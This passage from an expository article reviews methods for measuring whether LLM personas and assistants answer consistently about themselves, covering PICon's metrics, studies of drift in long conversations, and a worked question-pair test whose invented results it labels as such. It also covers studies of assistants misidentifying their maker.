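T is the number of replies, here 50, and t* is the position of the first reply with real content, since earlier replies contain nothing to contradict. The last formula is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of two numbers.

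External consistency has the same form:

external consistency = 2pc / (p + c)

Coverage, c, is the share of replies that contain something a web search could check. The non-refutation rate, p, is the share of claims that the search does not refute, calculated for each reply and then averaged. If the search refutes one of four claims in a reply, that reply scores 0.75. One persona gave a web address for a company called East Town Heritage Tours, but nobody had registered the address. Another named a real business school and a degree that the school does not offer.

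These checks cover only facts about the outside world. A search can confirm that Berkeley offers CS 161, but *PICon* does not try to establish whether the speaker taught it. The program also drops a claim if the persona denies that it meant the place or company the search found, so a persona can avoid refutation.

Retest consistency is simply the share of the ten opening questions that get the same answer at the end:

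retest consistency = matching answers / 10

*PICon* leaves out preferences and personality because an outgoing person may still like staying at home. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test personality. A simulated person rates its own character in a questionnaire, then responds to various situations. The score is the correlation between the self-description and the behaviour, so the test, like a question pair, doesn't require knowing the true facts. Simulations with a fuller profile matched their self-descriptions better than those with only a sample of raw chat.

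### Three statements about a spouse

One of the personas in *PICon* made these three claims, with the same name in the first two:

1. The marriage certificate gives the full name of the persona's spouse.
2. The person with that name died on October 26, 2004.
3. The date of the marriage on the certificate is June 27, 2018.

Any two of these claims can be true together. Claims 1 and 2 are compatible because the persona could be widowed, claims 1 and 3 describe an ordinary marriage, and claims 2 and 3 are compatible if the person who died was somebody else. But all three together mean that the persona married someone who had been dead for more than 13 years.

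Pairwise labels like those in Dialogue NLI would miss this. *PICon*'s evaluator compares each reply with everything before it, so it can detect the contradiction when the third claim appears. Whether it does depends on how strictly it judges, because its instructions are to choose a harmless interpretation wherever one exists, and the persona could conceivably have known two people with the same name.

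### How evasion lowers the score

The KAIST team tested 63 people and eight groups of ten personas. One group came from Character.ai, a commercial service, where the team chose personas that imitate real public figures. Two more came from OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, models with extra training for playing characters. Consistent LLM is the model Abdulhai and colleagues trained for consistency in 2025. In the other five groups, Google's Gemini 3 Flash played personas based on written profiles or life histories.

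| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
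| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Consistent LLM rarely contradicted itself, but only a fifth of its replies had real content. Many of the others had nothing to do with the question. An ordinary average of 0.96 and 0.20 would be 0.58. The harmonic mean is

2 × 0.96 × 0.20 / (0.96 + 0.20) = 0.384 / 1.16 = 0.33

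The published figure is 0.31 because the team calculated a score for each persona and then averaged the ten. Even with no contradictions, a speaker with a cooperativeness of 0.20 could score at most 2 × 0.20 / 1.20 = 0.33. For people, the same formula gives 2 × 0.94 × 0.86 / 1.80 = 0.90.

The team concludes that training a model to play a persona does not necessarily make it consistent under this kind of questioning. That is true of these two models, but the comparison is uneven because Consistent LLM started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while the five groups of written profiles used a much newer commercial model.

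### Do people really do better?

According to *PICon*, no group of personas is as consistent overall as people, but five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than people did. That gap is more than four standard errors for DeepPersona and Twin 2K 500, but only about one for Consistent LLM.

The human participants were describing their own lives, but the evaluator still found a contradiction in 6% of their replies, or about three per session. Some people may have made slips or been careless with the truth. Many were probably writing in a second language, since the interviews were in English and the sample leaned towards Korean nationals. The evaluator may also have misread some replies. A person describing a real identity therefore scores roughly 0.94 under this procedure, and a chatbot that scores 0.98 may just write more carefully.

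The non-contradiction rate also favours speakers who say little. If only useful answers could contradict earlier ones, then in 50 replies people contradicted themselves in 3 of 43 useful answers (7%), and Consistent LLM in 2 of 10 (20%). The other four groups with better non-contradiction rates than people still do better on this measure, at 3% to 5%. These rates are upper limits, since irrelevant replies can also contradict earlier ones. OpenCharacter's irrelevant replies must often have done so, because it contradicted itself in 46% of its replies and gave useful answers in only 11%.

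Character.ai scored higher than people on external consistency, 0.71 to 0.66, although the web searches refuted about 21% of its claims and only 5% of people's. Its score was still higher because 66% of its replies mentioned checkable things, against 51% for people. Mentioning such things may be easier for a persona modelled on a public figure.

In the retest, two groups scored higher than people, and Nemotron Personas and DeepPersona scored close enough to people that the difference could be chance. People lost some points for replies such as "I already answered that", which the evaluator marked as inconsistent.

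To rank the groups, the team drew each one's three scores on axes at equal angles and measured the area of the triangle. As a share of the largest possible triangle, that area is

(internal × external + external × retest + retest × internal) / 3

Readers can recalculate the ranking from the group averages by replacing the combined scores with the raw rates. The internal score becomes the non-contradiction rate, which leaves out evasion, and the external score becomes the non-refutation rate, which leaves out coverage.

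| What counts besides errors | People | Best group of personas |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion and coverage | 0.69 | Nemotron Personas, 0.60 |
| Evasion only | 0.86 | Nemotron Personas, 0.81 |
| Coverage only | 0.71 | Descriptive Persona, 0.70 |
| Neither | 0.89 | Descriptive Persona and Twin 2K 500, 0.95 |

When only errors count, people drop to fifth place, behind those two groups as well as Nemotron Personas (0.92) and, narrowly, DeepPersona (0.90). The headline result therefore depends on penalising speakers who reveal little.

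The team justifies this by arguing that evasion makes consistency "unmeasurable rather than high", and that researchers who want a substitute for human participants have little use for one that supplies no facts. The argument about evasion is convincing, because a persona that ignores four questions in five has not shown that it has a stable identity.

Coverage is harder to defend as part of consistency. Much of an ordinary life isn't recorded on the web, and the team gives the example of a real local bus route that no search engine lists. A person's true account of a childhood on that route adds nothing to their coverage score, while a persona can score highly by mentioning famous names in every reply. Coverage may indicate how useful a simulated person is, but reporting it separately would be clearer.

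### Ten personas per group and one model judge

Each group has only ten personas, so the order of the leading groups is uncertain. When the team drew three new samples of ten from the larger collections, Descriptive Persona's internal score rose from 0.73 to 0.83, level with Nemotron Personas. The web page for an earlier version of *PICon* lists Character.ai's cooperativeness as 0.66, not 0.81. None of these changes raises any group's internal score to the human score of 0.90.

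To check Gemini, the evaluator, five people labelled 200 replies from four sessions. Gemini's agreement with them, measured by AC1, was 0.829, compared with 0.885 among the people themselves. AC1 can be high even when judges flag different replies as contradictory, so these figures don't establish that Gemini finds the same contradictions as people. The team chose Gemini because it had the best score of 13 models on those same replies, which biases the 0.829 slightly upward. The evaluator's published instructions cover contradictions, web evidence and repeated answers. They don't define a cooperative reply, even though cooperativeness has a large effect on the ranking.

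The team avoided crowdsourcing platforms because workers there might use AI or make little effort, a sensible precaution given the suspected AI use on Mechanical Turk. Instead, it asked participants to recruit people they knew and paid each person $30 for the interview. However, acquaintances tend to resemble each other, and most participants were in their twenties, thirties or forties.

Recruitment stopped when the average scores stabilized. The team supports this with a statistical test that compares the whole sample before and after each wave. The two samples contain mostly the same people, so the test was very unlikely to find a difference.

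In a smaller experiment with one persona from each group, GPT-5 spent the whole session on a single subject. The average internal score fell from 0.69 to between 0.59 and 0.64. Some personas gave evasive replies. Others kept answering and contradicted themselves more, apparently because they made up details that were not in their profiles. The Character.ai persona's score fell from 0.75 to 0.49 when all the questions were about education.

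### The same questions in a new conversation

A chatbot can pass a retest by copying its earlier answer if that answer is still in the conversation. Some personas failed badly even with their earlier answers available, and one changed its birth year from 1999 to 1944. To rule out copying, the team asked the ten opening questions again in a new conversation. It then repeated this with the questions in a different order and the models set to always choose the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness from their replies.

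| Group | Same conversation | New conversation | New order, most probable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive Persona | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| DeepPersona | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Character.ai | 0.46 | 0.55 | Not tested |
| OpenCharacter | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

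No human figures exist for new conversations, so it is unclear how far 0.82 falls below what a person would score. People would presumably do very well, since few forget basic facts about themselves, such as how many children they have.

The two kinds of retest measure different things. Descriptive Persona, Twin 2K 500 and Nemotron Personas scored 0.09 to 0.16 lower when their first answers were no longer in view, so part of their stability within a conversation probably came from copying. OpenCharacter did much better in a new conversation than at the end of an interrogation, though its score of 0.59 was still poor for questions about one's own age and family. The forty questions between the first answers and the retest seem to have caused much of its inconsistency within the interrogation.

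Most of the randomness is gone, so the remaining differences in the last column must come mainly from the order of the questions. Consistent LLM gave matching answers only 15% of the time, so the age or religion it gave could depend on which question came first.

In *AwarenessBench*, Li and colleagues also used separate sessions for their 52 questions about a model's self-image. They removed any question that assumed a human past, such as one asking for the name of a first girlfriend. *PICon* can ask such questions because its personas are supposed to have lived human lives.

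### After a hundred rounds

A persona in *PICon* answers forty questions about itself between the two rounds of opening questions. A user who wants a recipe or a travel plan gives it fewer reminders of its role. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) compared these two kinds of conversation by having seven models play eight fictional characters, including the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds each. The user either interviewed the character, with questions such as "Where did you grow up?", or made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe.

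A model judge rated the replies from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, on style and on staying in character. In the conversations with ordinary requests, all three ratings had fallen significantly by about round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they fell significantly only in the last rounds. *PICon*'s retest follows an interview, the kind of conversation in which personas hold up best. The retest would probably be harder after forty ordinary requests, such as requests for recipes.

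The characters mostly faded into the ordinary assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues looked for combinations of words that distinguished a model in character from the same model without a persona, and found 41% fewer by the end of the conversations. Larger models lost less of their character, but even the largest lost some. The longest conversation took up less than three quarters of the model's context limit, so the models could read every conversation in full.

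This test measures fidelity, and much of it concerns style, so it does not give a rate of contradictions. The judge model was also imperfect. One of the researchers rated 250 replies, and agreement with the model had a kappa of 0.65. On the 1-to-5 ratings within conversations, the two gave the same score 64% of the time and were within one point of each other 94% of the time.

Long conversations can also change how a model answers when nobody has given it a character to play. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models questions about identity, experience and preferences after part of a long programming session. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one question could not affect the next. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

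When asked for its favourite programming language, one model denied having preferences after the meaningless text but chose Python after the real session. On five questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models moved away from the usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The change was often present at the earliest point tested and did not build up steadily. Unrelated programming sessions had a similar effect, so the effect did not depend on the details of one session. A short reminder of the assistant's role reversed the change in nearly all the models Ding and colleagues tried it on.

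## Building a question-pair test for a current chatbot: a worked example

The question pairs that Li and colleagues used in 2016 would still work on a current chatbot. The test proposed here builds on them. Nobody has run it, and all its results are invented.

Suppose a company's app offers ten chatbot characters, each with a written description that outsiders cannot see. A tester wants to know how consistent each character's statements about itself are.

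*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives the general form of such a test, for systems whose answers are hard to verify. If the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on are related in a certain way, P, then the outputs must be related in a certain way, Q:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In this test the inputs are two questions about one speaker, and Q means that both answers can be true.

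Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, found a similar conflict in a fairly recent model. They had models advise an imaginary household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at various tax levels. When the household's income was $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. When asked for the highest tax worth paying, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, although the household in that version was richer. The two sets of answers are inconsistent, whatever the correct price of a cleaner river may be.

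### Twelve pairs of four kinds

Judges give each pair of answers one of four labels:

- Agree: both answers can be true, and at least one of them would have ruled out some other answer to the other question.
- Conflict: the answers cannot both be true.
- Undetermined: neither answer restricts the other, or the verdict depends on a missing fact.
- Evasion: at least one answer has no checkable content.

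| | First question | Second question | Agree | Conflict | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **Rewording** | | | | |
| 1 | What colour are your eyes? | How would you describe your eye colour? | brown; dark brown | brown; blue | green; hazel |
| 2 | How tall are you? | What's your height? | 178 cm; 5 ft 10 in | 178 cm; 165 cm | 178 cm; about average |
| 3 | How many children do you have? | How many kids have you got? | two; two | two; none | two; a few |
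| | **Part and whole** | | | | |
| 4 | Which country do you live in? | Which city or town do you live in? | England; Leeds | England; Chicago | Canada; London |
| 5 | Which country were you born in? | Which continent were you born on? | Kenya; Africa | Kenya; Asia | Turkey; Asia |
| 6 | Which month is your birthday in? | What date is your birthday? | July; 20 July | July; 3 March | July; the 20th |
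| | **Exclusion** | | | | |
| 7 | Are you vegan or vegetarian? | Do you eat beef? | yes; no | yes; yes | no; no |
| 8 | Have you ever been to Japan? | Have you ever been to Asia? | yes; yes | yes; no | no; yes |
| 9 | Are you an only child? | Do you have a sister? | yes; no | yes; yes | no; no |
| | **Arithmetic** | | | | |
| 10 | How old are you? | What year were you born? | 34; 1992 | 34; 1988 | thirties; the nineties |
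| 11 | What year did you start your current job? | How many years have you been in your current job? | 2020; six | 2020; two | 2020; a while |
| 12 | How many people live in your home, including you? | How many people do you live with? | four; three | four; four | four; my family |

Pairs that reword the same question need the least interpretation, though the tester should decide in advance how much rounding to allow in answers about height. In part-and-whole pairs, the more specific answer usually determines the general one, but not always. Turkey, for example, lies in both Europe and Asia.

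Exclusion pairs are weaker because only one of the four combinations of yes and no is a conflict. A habit of saying yes can also raise or lower a chatbot's score on them. A chatbot that says yes to everything will fail pairs 7 and 9 but pass pair 8. Alexander and Kling suspect that a tendency towards yes, perhaps caused by the order of the options, may explain some of the votes in their study.

Arithmetic pairs, such as age and birth year, depend on the date. On 5 December 2026, a 34-year-old was born in 1992 or late in 1991. But a chatbot may not know the date. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for the date with no system prompt. GPT-5.5 answered correctly, but GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models did not know. A character that assumes the year is still 2024 might say it is 34 and was born in 1990. A judge would mark a conflict, even though the subtraction is right for 2024. The tester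 should therefore give the date at the start of every conversation.

### Pairs that look sound but fail

"Where is your home town?" and "Where do you live now?" make a poor pair because almost no answers to them can conflict. Someone who moved from Manchester to Madrid can truthfully give those two cities as answers, and a judge who marks the answers as a conflict will penalise a consistent character. Both questions need to refer to the same time, as in "Which country did you live in when you started school?" and "Which country was your first school in?"

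Asking about someone's job in two ways has a similar weakness, since the same person may be a nurse and a yoga teacher. Asking for the month and the season of the speaker's birthday isn't enough either, because "July" and "winter" are consistent if the speaker was born in Sydney but not if they were born in Leeds. The tester would also need to ask where the speaker was born.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* mainly uses constraints that always hold, but mentions that looser ones can reveal more possible violations for people to check later. The home town question could be used this way in an interview with chained questions, where the tester can ask when the speaker moved.

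### One conversation or two

The tester can ask both questions in one conversation or start a new conversation for each. In one conversation, the model can copy its first answer, as some personas in *PICon*'s retest probably did, so the test measures how well the model keeps to what it has just said. In two new conversations, the answers will agree reliably only if something outside the conversations fixes them, such as the character's description or the model's training.

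The main score comes from new conversations, because people who return to the app the next day expect the same character. A score from single conversations is worth reporting separately. *CAPE*, a 2025 framework for testing models' personalities, was created because most such tests ignore the earlier conversation.

Results from the two designs can differ. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models playing patients answered a symptom questionnaire. For five of the six models, scores typically varied by only 2% to 4% across 50 separate runs. But when the conversation also included nine neutral exchanges, scores rose as it went on for four of the five models tested.

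*Stable Personas* (2026) found that between turns 6 and 18 of a conversation, models' descriptions of their assigned personas hardly changed, but observers' ratings of how strongly the models showed those personas fell for the high- and moderate-intensity versions. A question-pair test would miss this decline because it records only what a model says about itself.

When both questions in a pair share a conversation, the tester should reverse their order in half of the runs. The tester should also start a new conversation for each pair, because the answers to one pair could affect the answers to the next.

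Both questions also need the same instructions about how to answer. In Alexander and Kling's study, the maximum taxes Claude Haiku 4.5 named were 2.8 times as high when it could reason first as when it had to reply with only a figure. GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high.

### Sampling settings and repeated runs

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's replies. Setting it to zero makes the results look more consistent, which can hide the instability the tester is looking for. If a character says it lives in Leeds 55% of the time and in York 45% of the time, at zero it would nearly always say Leeds. The tester should therefore use the same temperature as the app.

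Miller gives a statistical reason for leaving the temperature unchanged. In one of his examples, lowering it to zero removes the randomness within each question but triples the smallest variance the scores can have, because each question then scores either zero or full marks. Even at zero, replies can differ. Parikh cites an experiment in which one model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs.

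Repeating each question is a better way to reduce noise. In another of Miller's examples, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

Five runs are a reasonable compromise. With 12 question pairs and ten characters, they produce 600 pairs of answers from 1,200 conversations.

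### Labelling the answers

The tester screens two people with planted contradictions, then has them label each pair of answers independently. They see both questions and both answers, but not the character's name.

Krishna and Jain also used four labels in their test of whether models knew their own developer: correct, wrong, wrong but hedged or indirect, and no clear identity. A language model assigned the labels, and when the researchers checked some by hand, they found that it had not consistently separated direct from hedged errors. "Conflict" and "undetermined" are likely to be similarly hard to separate, so the tester should write down how to label borderline cases, such as green and hazel eyes, before labelling begins.

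The tester should publish the share of each of the four labels. Counting "undetermined" as "agree" would give vague characters credit for consistency they haven't shown, and counting it as "conflict" would record contradictions they never made.

### Swapping the characters' answers

The ten characters could all score well by giving the same consensus answers, a loophole that the 2016 test left open.

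To check for this, the tester pairs each character's first answer with a different character's second answer. For example, one character's country goes with another's city. The judges label these swapped pairs in the same way, without knowing which pairs are swapped. The score is then

persona effect = agreement rate for own answers − agreement rate for swapped answers

Ten identical characters would agree 100% of the time with themselves and with each other, so the effect would be 0. Characters that evade every question would also score 0, because neither rate counts evasions as agreement. A high score requires each character's answers to be consistent with each other and different from the other characters' answers.

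The effect can be low even when the chatbot's answers are consistent. If the company deliberately wrote ten characters who all live in England, swapping countries and cities among them will still produce many agreements. The tester should therefore publish both rates and the difference.

### Calculating the result

These invented results show the number of answer pairs with each label, out of 50 for each question pair:

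| Question pair | Agree | Conflict | Undetermined | Evasion | Agree when swapped | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Eye colour | 31 | 14 | 2 | 3 | 17 | 28 |
| 2. Height | 28 | 17 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 46 |
| 3. Children | 38 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 36 |
| 4. Country and city | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 60 |
| 5. Birth country and continent | 45 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 25 | 40 |
| 6. Birthday | 22 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 34 |
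| 7. Diet and beef | 41 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 35 | 12 |
| 8. Japan and Asia | 33 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 27 | 12 |
| 9. Only child and sister | 29 | 7 | 11 | 3 | 21 | 16 |
| 10. Age and birth year | 36 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 11. Current job | 25 | 18 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 38 |
| 12. Household | 37 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 46 |
| Total | 408 | 117 | 41 | 34 | 192 | 36 |

The characters' own answers agree in 408 of 600 cases (68%) and conflict in 117 (19.5%). The swapped answers agree in 192 cases (32%), so the persona effect is 68 − 32 = 36 percentage points.

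The swap greatly changes how the four kinds of pair compare. Own answers agree about equally often for exclusion pairs (69%) and arithmetic pairs (65%). But the effect averages only 13 points for exclusion pairs, compared with 49 for arithmetic pairs, because most characters eat beef and few share a birth year.

The confidence interval has to account for how much the result depends on these particular 12 question pairs. One way is to draw 12 times at random from the 12 effects, putting each one back before the next draw, so a sample might contain pair 10 twice and pair 7 not at all. The tester averages the 12 drawn effects, repeats the procedure 10,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the averages, which here is about 27 to 45 points.

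Resampling individual answer pairs instead would give an interval of about 31 to 41 points. This is too narrow because, as in the 2016 experiment, results for the same question pair are not independent. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose mental health problems, deals with a similar difficulty. Its prompts included five rewordings of each questionnaire item, so it averaged the results for each of 42 symptoms and calculated the error from those averages.

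Even 27 to 45 is probably too narrow. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, resampling and the standard formula both gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few items. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Using the t-distribution, which corrects for small samples, widens the interval here to about 25 to 47 points. Writing more question pairs would narrow it more than adding runs. With 48 pairs and the same spread, the interval would be about half as wide.

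To compare two chatbots, the tester should subtract one chatbot's effect from the other's on each question pair, then resample the 12 differences. Miller recommends paired comparison because the same questions are often hard for both models. In his example, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

These intervals apply only to the ten characters in the app. A claim about characters in general would require resampling the characters too.

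### The same character in a survey and in a chat

A score also depends on the kind of task. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (June 2025), Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens gave five models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, replied to single questions, and held short chats.

They measured inconsistency with entropy, which is 0 when every response shows the same trait and 1 when responses are spread evenly over all the options:

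entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log |X|

P(x) is the share of responses that show trait x, and |X| is the number of possible traits. If eight of ten posts sound happy and two sound sad, the entropy is 0.72.

The models were most consistent in surveys, essays and posts. In the single replies and short chats, their assigned traits were not significantly more consistent than their unassigned ones. Someone who tested these personas only with a survey would have overestimated how consistent they were in conversation.

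Reusens and colleagues counted neutral responses as inconsistent, so these results don't mean that the models contradicted themselves in chat. A question about music gives a character little reason to mention politics, and many of the neutral replies would be "undetermined" under the four-outcome rule. Follow-up replies made the models slightly more consistent, apparently because the models had more room to express the persona.

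The 12 question pairs resemble a survey more than ordinary chat. A second round, scored separately, could include the same questions in a conversation about something else, such as dinner plans.

### An assistant speaking as itself

An assistant with no character to play has no eye colour or birthday, so it needs other questions:

| First question | Second question | Example of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
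| Which company made you? | Who developed you? | Google; OpenAI |
| Which model are you? | Which company made you? | Claude; OpenAI |
| Which model are you? | Which version of Claude are you? | Gemini; Claude 3 Opus |
| Can you recall our past chats? | What did we discuss last week? | no; your holiday plans |

The tester knows some of the true answers here, so they can score each pair for both coherence and truth. On a new account with no history, any answer that names a topic from last week is false. On an older account, the tester needs to know whether the product has a memory feature and whether it is turned on.

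The second question in the third pair makes an assumption that is false for every assistant except Claude. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models similar questions in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o corrected the false assumption every time. Through the API, the connection that software developers use, it had no system prompt and routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0. A tester should therefore use the same product as the chatbot's users.

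Gemini 2.0 Flash typically answered the same question by saying it was Claude and that Anthropic had trained it. That reply is internally consistent but false. Four models that reason before answering named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

An earlier study, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves, most often by naming the wrong creator. The researchers had 77 questions and stopped questioning a model after its first error, so the result shows how many models made at least one error, not how often they made them. They also surveyed 208 users about hypothetical errors. Misidentification reduced users' willingness to keep using a model more than inconsistent answers to a repeated question did.

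Swapping also works for assistants, using another company's assistant instead of another character. If the model name one assistant gives fits the maker the other names, the two are probably giving a shared answer. This is a realistic worry because, as Parikh notes, models converge strongly on everyday questions such as "Name a color."

The tester's information can also be wrong. Parikh checked 96 services that offered open models through the OpenRouter marketplace and found that 92 matched the model they advertised. One service sold as Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, identified itself as Google's Gemma 4 in two of three replies. Its answers to one-word questions also resembled Gemma 4's, and the number of tokens (units of text) it billed for matched the way Gemma 4 divides text. A tester who relied on the label would have marked those truthful replies as errors. The provider said it was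 serving Meta's official release but did not address the billing evidence.
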